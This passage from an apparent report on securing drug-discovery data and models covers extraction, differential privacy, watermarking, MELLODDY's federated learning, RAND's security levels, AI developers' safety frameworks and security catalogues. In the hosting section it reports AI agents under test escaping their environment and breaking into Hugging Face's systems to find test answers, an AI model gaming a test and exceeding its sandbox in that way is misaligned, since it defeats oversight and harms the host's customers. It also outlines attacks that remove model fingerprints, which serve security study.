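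In drug discovery, legitimate use can look like an attack. A design program may submit tens of thousands of molecules to a toxicity predictor in one night, and someone training a copy of the predictor on its outputs would do the same. A company can make extraction harder by returning "toxic" or "not toxic" instead of a precise probability, but chemists then lose information they could use to rank similar compounds.

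Monitoring software looks for behaviour that is unusual for an account, such as a chemist who normally opens 50 records a day suddenly opening 50,000. Unlike encryption, it can catch someone who has permission to open the files. It is less effective for accounts that train models, because they normally read the whole collection. AI agents create a similar problem. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a guide by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, advises companies to check whether they can tell an agent's actions from a person's in their logs, and to test whether they can quickly shut down an agent that misbehaves.

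### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single training record from the finished model. In the usual method, the training program caps how far each molecule can move the weights and then adds random noise to every update. A training method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and any set *R* of possible results,

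P(*M*(*D*) is in *R*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *R*)

A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. With *ε* = 1, for example, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given molecule in the training data as without it. In the earlier membership inference example, a likelihood ratio of 20 raised the chance that a candidate was a training molecule from 10% to 69%. Capping the ratio at 2.7 would limit that chance to 23%. Most practical versions also allow a very small probability that the guarantee fails.

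The noise makes the model less accurate and most limits what it learns from unusual molecules. The model can still learn the effect of a fragment shared by thousands of compounds, but an unusual active compound may have no close relatives in the data. These unusual molecules also most need protection, because Krüger and colleagues found that attacks were especially good at identifying them.

### Evidence that a rival's model is a copy

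If these defences fail, the owner may need to show that a rival's model was derived from its own. It can add a watermark before any theft occurs, for example by training a toxicity predictor to give false answers for a few secret molecules that no chemist would submit. A rival's model that gives the same false answers is probably a copy. The owner can also compare model fingerprints, which are features that a model already has, such as patterns in its weights. Researchers use the terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" loosely. Model fingerprints are unrelated to the chemical fingerprints that describe molecules.

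Thieves often continue training a stolen model, so a useful mark has to survive further training. In *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas and colleagues (2022) tested a range of watermarks for image models against attempts to remove them and found none robust in practice. Xu and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They trained 11 language models to give a set reply to a secret prompt, and the models still gave it after ordinary fine-tuning.

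But a thief who suspects a mark will try to get around it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against ten recent fingerprinting methods. The attacks stopped owners from identifying their models, and the models remained useful.

Comparing the weights directly is more reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models started from separate random weights. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests correctly identified every related pair. They still worked after long fine-tuning, and one version worked even after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. But the owner needs the rival's weights to run the tests, and usually needs a court order to get them.

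Tests on weights cannot detect distillation, because the student model has its own weights. A developer can instead watermark the text that its model produces by slightly favouring certain words. Sander and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that they could detect a student trained on such text even when only 5% of its training data was watermarked. However, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) found ways to remove inherited watermarks, including one that did not make the student noticeably worse.

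These experiments all used image classifiers or general language models, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work on chemical models. A watermark in a toxicity predictor would probably not survive distillation, because a rival is unlikely to query the secret molecules by chance.

An owner can also mark the data by planting decoy records, which are invented compounds with invented results. Suppose it plants 20, and an unrelated model would match each invented result 10% of the time. If a rival's model matches eight of the 20, the probability of at least that many matches by chance is about 1 in 2,400, assuming the matches are independent. The owner could give each partner different decoys to tell whose copy leaked. Opening a decoy file can also trigger an alarm if nobody has a legitimate reason to open it.

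Decoys also have drawbacks. The owner must keep them out of its own training data and warn its chemists about them without letting the list of decoys leak. They don't help against a rival that uses the stolen data only to decide which experiments to skip.

### How MELLODDY trained a shared model

Companies that want to learn from each other's data can reduce the risk of theft by never handing it over. The ten drug companies in MELLODDY did this with federated learning. Each first prepared its data on its own premises, using a common program that turned every structure into a chemical fingerprint. The companies removed the structures, assay names and targets before loading the data onto the training platform. Fingerprints are still sensitive because researchers can work back from them to the structures, as *Neuraldecipher* describes. Each company kept its fingerprints in its own cloud account.

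The model had two parts:

*h* = *σ*(*W*₀*x*)  and  *y*ₙ = *W*ₙ*h*

Here *x* is a molecule's fingerprint and *σ* is a simple non-linear function. The weights *W*₀ form the trunk, which all ten companies shared and which learned molecular features useful in many assays. The weights *W*ₙ form company *n*'s private head, which turned those features into predictions for that company's assays. No company saw another's head, so none learned which assays the others ran.

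Each round of training had four steps:

1. Every company ran the current model on a batch of its own data and calculated the gradients.
2. It updated its private head itself, and added secret numbers, called masks, to the gradients for the trunk.
3. A central server added up the ten masked sets of gradients.
4. The companies removed the last mask from the total and made the same change to their copies of the trunk.

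The masks cancel out when the server adds the masked gradients. Suppose three companies have gradients of 4, 1 and −2 for one weight. Companies A and B agree on a secret number, 7, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 3, and B and C with 5. The server receives 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 from A, 1 − 7 + 5 = −1 from B and −2 − 3 − 5 = −10 from C. These add up to 3, the same as the sum of the original gradients, but the server can't recover any one company's gradient. In MELLODDY, each company added another mask that was hidden from the server, so the server could not recover the total either.

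Most of the project's 2.6 billion measurements were screening results at a single concentration, which helped train the trunk but did not count when the companies tested the model. The more detailed results, 100 million in all, covered about 20 million compounds and over 40,000 assays. Even so, the companies had results for far less than 1% of possible compound-assay pairs. Computing for the third and final year cost about $1.2 million.

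### A modest gain and some remaining leakage

All ten companies got better predictions from the shared model than from their own data alone, but the improvement was small. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical gain of 4% for sorting molecules into active and inactive, and 2% for predicting numerical values. These percentages measure how much of the gap to a perfect score the model closed:

gain = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

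*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' original scores for sorting molecules at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Gains are measured as a share of the gap to a perfect score, so a 4% gain raises a score of 0.7 to 0.712 (0.7 + 0.04 × 0.3). For numerical predictions, the original scores were 0.3 to 0.4, and a 2% gain raises a score of 0.35 to 0.363.

More encouragingly, the range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by about 10%. The project's results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), reports markedly larger gains on assays of safety and of how the body handles a compound. Henderson notes that companies widely treat problems in these areas as a routine part of business that they all face, so they are least reluctant to share these data.

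The same paper reports diminishing returns as the amount of data grew. The benefits were also uneven. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, told Amsen. So the companies with the most to lose from a leak had the least reason to take part. Paying them for their contributions might help, but the masks that protect each company's gradients also make its contribution hard to measure.

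Without the masks, membership inference would have been a serious risk. Oldenhof and colleagues report that it was over 90% accurate when the attacker could see the gradients from a single company. With the masks, a company could still find out that someone in the group had trained on a certain molecule, but not who. That protection depended on all ten companies staying in every round. If one left, the others could compare the totals before and after and attribute the difference to it. The project's engineers suggested addressing this by contract, for example by letting companies join or leave only in groups.

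The design also assumed that participants would follow the rules, even if they were curious about each other's data. If nine companies had pooled their updates, they could have subtracted them from the total to recover the tenth company's. An outside firm audited the platform, and at least three of the drug companies had to review every later change to the code. These checks made cheating harder but could not stop companies from privately sharing their updates.

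Differential privacy would have given a mathematical guarantee, but the engineers rejected it because it reduced accuracy too much. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) explains that joint projects typically use a version that hides each participant's entire dataset instead of single records. With only ten participants, the shared model would have to be almost the same whether or not a given company took part, so the companies could learn little from one another.

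The engineers considered the remaining risks acceptable, given the masks and the contracts. Their conclusion is more cautious and better supported than Henderson's claim that no partner could work out another's molecules from the shared updates.

### Federated models of protein structure

Several newer projects build on MELLODDY. In 2025 Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, which lets other companies use some of its models if they allow Lilly to train the models on their data. Amsen reports that TuneLab received more than 600 applications and had accepted only about 50 by April 2026, partly to avoid the uneven contributions that had been a problem in MELLODDY. Another project, FAITE, is testing federated learning on antibodies and similar drugs with five companies.

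The largest published gains come from models of protein structure, for which public data is scarcer. The main public archive holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, a Berlin company that runs federated projects for drug makers. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that Apheris announced one such project in October 2025, in which AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda agreed to fine-tune OpenFold3 together.

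The five companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on another 1,056. Apheris reports that the model placed 46.8% of molecules correctly in the protein, up from 28.9%. The best public model was about ten percentage points behind.

These gains cannot fairly be compared with MELLODDY's, which look much smaller, because the baselines differ. MELLODDY compared its shared model with models that each company had trained on its own private data, whereas OpenFold3's starting score came from a model trained on public data. Training on any one company's structures, without federation, would have produced some of the improvement. Apheris says the shared model also beat every model trained on a single company's data, which is the fairer comparison, but these scores do not show by how much. The test structures also came from the same five companies, so the model may do less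 well on structures from other sources.

Federated training also conflicts with egress limits. According to Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation*, each company sent out an update of roughly 2 gigabytes every few minutes. That is larger than OpenFold3 itself and 20 times the size of a file with two million structures. At 1 megabit per second, a single update would take over four hours. Apheris calls the project's actual limit of "10 mb/s" very stringent. Even if this means megabits and not megabytes, a file with two million structures could be sent out in 80 seconds. A participating company cannot restrict the volume enough to protect its data, so it has to rely on checking what its software sends.

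Sharing a model also creates more places to steal it from. The participating companies own the weights, and each receives a copy. A theft from the company with the weakest security would expose the model that all five paid for. Apheris says that simulated attacks confirm that its models do not leak sensitive information. This is a stronger claim than MELLODDY's engineers made, and such tests can rule out only the attacks they include.

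The companies evidently consider the risk worthwhile. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca in a follow-up project, AISB Bind, to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. The project will train its model on screening results and measurements of binding strength as well as structures, so more of each company's assay data will influence a model that its competitors hold.

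Some researchers would rather produce new data and publish it. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, suggested to Amsen that this might be better than more complex federated learning. OpenBind, a project led by Britain's Diamond Light Source, hopes to work with other laboratories to eventually determine half a million structures of proteins with small molecules attached. Publishing data removes the risk of theft, but companies are unlikely to publish the targets and compounds they are working on now.

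### Private models on outside hosts

An outside host such as Hugging Face makes it easy to share private models and datasets with colleagues and partners, and may run its servers better than a drug company would. But a thief can then reach the files through either the customer's keys or the host's systems. FulcrumSec says it entered Novo Nordisk's accounts on Hugging Face, which would not require a weakness in Hugging Face.

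In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems to look for the test answers. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company was still assessing whether this affected customers' data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face added findings about customers' content on 27 July.

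For those eleven days, a drug company with private models on the site could replace its access keys, as Hugging Face recommended, but it could not inspect the host's logs to see whether anyone had copied its files. Lowenstein Sandler advises customers to ask whether their contracts require a host to notify them when an incident elsewhere on a shared platform affects their files. A customer could also ask for its own access logs and a deadline for the host to report what an intruder opened.

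A customer can better protect its files by encrypting them before upload and keeping the key, so that an intruder at the host would get only scrambled data. But the host could not then run the model or display the dataset, which is much of why customers use a host. Confidential computing is a possible compromise if the host offers it.

Keeping everything in-house removes the host's weaknesses but leaves the company responsible for all the security work, and FulcrumSec says it also moved through several of Novo Nordisk's other systems. Deciding file by file makes more sense. A model fine-tuned on published molecules can stay with a host at little risk. A model trained on a few dozen molecules for an undisclosed target reveals much more, and is small enough to run on the company's own computers.

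## Security levels for model weights and research know-how

How much protection a company needs depends on who is likely to attack it. AI developers often discuss this using a scale from RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale grades attackers by their resources and a company's security by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. In 2026 RAND researchers extended the scale to the know-how behind the models. Much of it applies to drug companies, although neither study was written for them.

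### Five grades of attacker

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. They include cracking passwords, bribing staff, using a model's answers to copy it and, at the extreme, a military takeover of the building. Some cost very little. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND sorts attackers into five grades, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each grade has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, with a list of suggested measures. A company at one level should also have the measures for every level below it.

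| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources, up to | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
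| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Output limits built into hardware, confidential computing, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
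| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted hardware suppliers |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes that stronger attackers will know of flaws that the defenders don't know about.

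Strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen by a bribed employee or from a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

### How RAND estimated feasibility

RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation. It asked them to imagine that the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. A method counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft needed further steps. RAND showed the experts its draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person.

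The published scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not calculated averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND overruled experts where the evidence contradicted them, for example when one called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

The scores apply to a single attempt, so they understate the danger to a company that faces many. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

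RAND then used the scores to assign defences to levels, generally placing a defence against a method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker grades of attacker and above 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore those methods.

The lower levels rest on firmer evidence than the higher ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND suspects its scores for states are too low, because many of its national security interviewees said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

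### Know-how in code, documents and conversation

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's follow-up on this know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. They list 44 ways to steal it. Most come from the earlier study, and six are new:

- persuading someone to reveal an insight in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- reading it over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
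- watching or listening from inside
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks the insight.

A company can keep a model's weights in a single file on a few guarded servers. An insight may exist in source code, a slide presentation, a chat message and several people's memories at the same time, and the company has to protect all of these because a thief needs only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most important insights are also short enough to explain at a party, and they give as one example the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

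The researchers drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and keys, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They were most concerned about people, including employees who unintentionally give something away.

The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five grades of attacker. Each builds on the measures for weights at the same level. At ISL2 a company also shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it and has formal procedures for departing staff. At ISL3 it divides its research into formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people, and bans work on personal devices. At ISL4 it encrypts the compartments separately, restricts foreign travel and plants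 false information to trace leaks. ISL5 forbids remote work on the protected insights and may require living quarters on site.

A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

### Which report fits a compound library

Neither report covers compound libraries. The 2024 study leaves out training data, and the 2026 report excludes raw datasets. A drug company that wants to use the scale has to decide whether its library is more like model weights or research know-how.

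A compound library seems more like model weights than research know-how, because it is a set of files with a definite location. Nobody can memorise two million structures, so a rival that wants to train a model on the data needs the files, which the company can guard.

But the 2024 study assumes that weights are very large and that few people need to read them. A compound library is too small for an output limit to protect, and chemists have to read it every day.

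A library is also much more like an insight than like model weights in that the theft of a small part can reduce its value. One per cent of a model's weights is close to useless without the rest, but one per cent of a library might contain every compound in an unannounced programme. A chemist can repeat the name of a target or the reason a series failed in one sentence.

The 2026 report is therefore the better starting point. Its measures also cover files, since every insight level includes the weight measures of the same level. A company that follows it would keep the full collection on servers, let chemists search it without downloading it, and divide access by project.

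Compartments will hinder the staff who train property predictors, because they need data from every project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. A drug company could have a small team train the predictors and give everyone else only the predictions.

### The reported route into Novo Nordisk

This table applies the levels to a real company, using FulcrumSec's unconfirmed account of its intrusion. The matches are inferences from RAND's lists of measures, and neither RAND nor any investigator has published such an analysis.

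| Step FulcrumSec reported | Measure that would probably have stopped it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Found an access token on a company website | No access keys in code sent to visitors' browsers | ISL2 |
| Found more passwords and keys in the company's code and used them to reach other systems | Secure software development standards, with each account limited to what it needs | SL2 |
| Stayed inside after the company noticed it on GitHub | Security staff always available, with a plan for rapid response | SL2 |
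| Reached models on Hugging Face without being noticed | Central, restricted storage for weights, with automatic alerts for unusual access | SL3 |
| Reached compound data in the CDD Vault | Access by role and project, which would have limited the loss, and temporary permissions, which might have prevented it | ISL2 and ISL3 |
| Copied out 1.3 terabytes | Software that detects and blocks large transfers | ISL3 |

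The last measure would have helped protect only files on Novo Nordisk's own network, not those a thief could download directly from Hugging Face or the CDD Vault.

On this reading, level 2 measures would have stopped this attack at the first step. They still might not have been enough, because FulcrumSec probably belongs in OC3, with the professional criminal groups, and could have looked for another way in, such as the stolen employee logins that Ransomnews found.

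A company can also have the right policy but overlook one website when applying it. RAND considers such blind spots the most important concern at SL2, and a large company with many old sites and outside accounts will find it hard to eliminate them all.

### What AI companies commit to

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that link a model's abilities to the security it needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) distinguishes between what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as the current version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Three of its four thresholds concern the theft of weights:

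| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
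| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Fund ambitious "moonshot" research on security | Roughly SL4, with controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

SL4 appears only in the last column, which lists recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow on its own. Anthropic had previously committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. GovAI explains that Anthropic now thinks some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

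The gap between plan and recommendation already matters because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic recommends that a developer in that position have security at roughly SL4, but it does not appear to have published evidence that its own security meets that level.

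The recommendation may also be too weak for its stated purpose. Anthropic wants developers at this threshold to withstand even teams backed by top-tier states. RAND defines SL4 as stopping most standard operations by such states but not their top-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious priority.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections differ from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. ASL-3 aims to stop weight theft by non-state attackers, according to ETO AGORA's summary of an earlier version of the policy (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*). In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders, broadly those who have or can request access to systems that process the weights (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including senior researchers, so a company can meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

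In October 2024 Anthropic listed security controls it planned to use and said many were already in place. The list included giving staff only temporary access to weights, requiring a colleague's approval each time, and planting fake model weights to catch intruders. These resemble SL3 measures, but the list does not show how well they work. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they were effective.

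A developer's suppliers can weaken its security, as a recent incident at Anthropic shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models. The route stayed open for several weeks until an outsider reported it in April 2026, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. Nobody took any weights, and the incident is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards them.

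The other three companies' frameworks differ in how specific they are. The versions described here date from 2025, and the companies may have changed them since:

- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it.
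- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets its own standards, called High and Critical, without tying them to RAND's levels. OpenAI said it would halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it had defined adequate protections.
- Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 limits access to high-risk models to a core research team and promises protection against hacking, but does not name a security level.

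None of the four companies appears to have published an independent assessment that places its weight security at a particular RAND level. Some secrecy about defences is reasonable because the details would help attackers, but an outside auditor could confirm a company's level without publishing them.

### Whether the highest level is worth its cost

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment, such as secure hardware modules for running AI models, did not exist. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February, it cited RAND's view as one reason why a single company could not promise the strongest protections. Anthropic has since started its moonshot projects but has not claimed to have reached the goal.

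RAND's experts disagreed about whether SL5 is the right goal. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, SL5 would give a company little protection from those states, though the company would still be better defended against everyone else.

They also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that companies could avoid much of this conflict by building software that lets researchers work with a model without being able to copy it.

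Such software cannot protect an idea in a researcher's head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security to conflict more sharply with research speed for insights than for weights. Their experts generally agreed that strong protection was necessary against states and very expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the price. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

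A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead of its rivals and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the chance of such a theft within a year is *p*, and stricter security would prevent it, the developer gains from that security as long as it slows research by less than

*p* × *L* / 12

Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months between closed and open-weight models. For a developer with a four-month lead and a 50% chance of theft, the break-even slowdown is 17%. With the same lead and a 10% chance of theft, it is 3%. If the lead is a year and the chance of theft is 50%, the developer could accept a slowdown of up to 50%. These theft probabilities are invented, and nobody has published a good measurement of how much the stricter levels slow research.

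This calculation and the speed of ordinary progress both support the view that secrecy has little value when rivals catch up within months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a four-month lead in methods would need about 29% less computing (1 − 2^(−4/8) ≈ 0.29). That saving is useful, but a rival with enough chips could do without it.

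There are two good replies. First, rivals may be catching up partly by copying, in which case better security would lengthen the lead. Second, the calculation includes only the developer's competitive position. If a stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, even a few months' delay might give governments time to prepare, and the public would benefit more than the developer that paid for the security.

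That second reply also explains why companies hesitate to act alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as the lead lasts. The argument is reasonable for one company, but if every developer adopts it, none will act first. Governments could instead impose security levels through regulation.

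### Valuable models that the frameworks leave out

The AI companies' frameworks rank models mainly by the harm that misuse could cause. Anthropic's framework covers catastrophic risks, which it describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Serious dangers can still fall outside its thresholds. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that offensive hacking, which prompted more changes in Anthropic's latest risk report than anything else, is not one of the framework's four threat models.

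The thresholds do not consider commercial value. A drug company might spend ten years collecting the data for a model that predicts whether compounds will damage the liver. Losing the model could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, but the thief could not do much harm with it. Under a framework like Anthropic's, this model would not trigger extra security, while a model that could design new pathogens would, even if it were cheap and nobody would pay for it.

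Some drug-discovery models can be used to cause harm. A general toxicity predictor could help a rival company avoid poisons, but it could also help a terrorist find them. A drug company should therefore assess a model's potential for misuse as well as its value. If the two assessments lead to different security levels, the company should use the higher one.

RAND's scale is more flexible than the frameworks built on it. The 2024 study focuses on large general-purpose models and excludes those whose weights are not critical to secure, but public danger is only one of its reasons for calling a model critical. The 2026 report lets each organisation decide which insights deserve protection. A drug company can use both by working out which attackers want its files.

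For most compound libraries, level 3 is a sensible target because the most likely thieves are criminal groups, competitors and the company's own staff. Vaccine research during a pandemic may attract state intelligence services, which would justify level 4. A company that relies on dozens of contract laboratories would struggle to apply level 4 measures to its whole library, but it could apply them to one programme for a year or two.

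## Model theft in general security catalogues and in regulation

Security teams at most companies work from general catalogues of attacks and controls rather than from RAND's scale. Auditors and customers also use these catalogues to question companies about their defences. If a catalogue omits model theft, a company that works through every entry may still never plan for that threat.

Suppose an intruder finds a drug company's access key and uses it to copy a chemical language model with ten million weights, along with the assay data the company used to fine-tune it. General security catalogues cover this theft unevenly, and most laws on the security of AI models do not apply to it.

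### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a free catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS lists "AI Intellectual Property Theft" as an external harm, alongside financial and reputational harm. It treats theft as the result of an attack and describes the methods in other entries. An attacker can exfiltrate the model's files or train a copy on its answers. ATLAS calls the second method extracting the model, while AI developers call it distillation.

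The example falls under five entries:

1. Valid Accounts, because the intruder logs in with a working key
2. Data from Information Repositories, if the assay data is in a shared database
3. AI Artifact Collection, which covers both models and datasets
4. Exfiltration via Cyber Means, when the files leave the network
5. AI Intellectual Property Theft, the harm to the owner.

The exfiltration entry is two sentences long and refers the reader to ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of hacking techniques. The controls relevant to the example are also general, such as restricting model stores and training data to approved users and encrypting sensitive files. MITRE gives more advice on countering attacks through queries, including limiting the number of queries and making answers less precise. However, it warns that limits may not help against attacks that need few queries, and it recommends less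 precise answers only for predictive models, not for models that generate molecules.

ATLAS also grades how well established each technique is. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked against a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it. Intellectual property theft and model extraction are realized, but membership inference is only feasible. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) says users can now filter the catalogue by these grades to set priorities. A drug company that did so would deal with exposed keys before membership inference. That order fits the modest success rates in Krüger and colleagues' experiments.

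Two of the case studies linked to the theft entry are close to the example. According to PromptRiskDB's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, which reproduces ATLAS entries, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private registries of software packages on the internet in 2023. The packages contained more than 1,000 AI models that anyone could download without logging in. That year, a researcher also set up Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations. Employees asked to join, and the researcher gained full access to any models they uploaded.

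D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, has a page on *AI Intellectual Property Theft* that repeats the ATLAS definition but does not yet connect this kind of theft to any of the digital objects that D3FEND uses to match attacks with defences.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes lists of the ten risks it considers most important in a field. Its draft *Machine Learning Security Top Ten* of 2023 puts "Model Theft" fifth and defines it as an attacker gaining access to a model's parameters. The controls it recommends include encryption, access control, watermarks and monitoring.

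The 2023 edition of OWASP's list for language models ranked "Model Theft" tenth. That entry covered copying and exfiltration as well as imitation through queries. The 2025 edition replaced it with "Unbounded Consumption", which covers excessive use of a model by customers or attackers. The new entry includes model theft only when an attacker does it through a very large number of queries, so it does not cover the intruder in the example, who sends none.

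The new entry recommends strict access controls on model repositories, so a company that follows all its advice would still be better protected. But a company that reads only the heading and description would think about traffic and computing bills. *Intellectual Property (IP) Theft of Models*, a risk entry from the security vendor Pillar Security, shows how the change can cause confusion. Its example is an insider who copies a model from a repository, yet it maps this risk to Unbounded Consumption.

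OWASP's AI Exchange, a longer guide, fits the example better and is the better starting point for a drug company that wants to use OWASP's material. It has separate entries for leaks of training data, model parameters and source code during development, and for theft of a model in use.

### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI 100-2*, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classes model extraction as a privacy attack, along with membership inference and data reconstruction, and defines it as learning about a model's architecture and parameters by querying the model. This definition excludes copying the model's files, presumably because that requires no machine learning. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, quotes NIST in a draft entry called *Model extraction and theft*. The entry also covers exfiltration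 of model files, but it applies only to non-generative models, so it would not cover a chemical language model.

NIST's guidance for developers is more useful here. *SP 800-218A* (2024), on secure development of generative AI, recommends protecting model weights, training data and fine-tuning data from unauthorised access. It is voluntary and applies as easily to a small chemical model as to a large language model. A January 2025 NIST draft, *AI 800-1*, includes managing the risk of model theft among its objectives, but it concerns models that could help people cause serious public harm. In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI.

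ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI in organisations, and an outside auditor can certify that a company complies. The standard has 38 reference controls, on subjects such as impact assessments, data quality and suppliers, and the company must justify any it leaves out. None is specifically about theft, although the guidance on operating AI systems lists model stealing as a threat to consider. Pillar Security maps model theft to controls A.6.2.4 and A.10.2, but these concern testing an AI system and dividing responsibilities with outside parties, so neither would have kept the intruder out.

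ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, is more relevant to model theft than ISO/IEC 42001. Its controls include access restriction, encryption, monitoring and data-leak prevention, which apply to any valuable file. A drug company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not ISO/IEC 27001 has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, which is weak evidence that its models are hard to steal.

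### What the catalogues leave out

| Catalogue | Copied model | Copied assay data |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Covered | Covered as a dataset or as data in a repository |
| OWASP machine-learning list | Covered by Model Theft | No entry for copied files |
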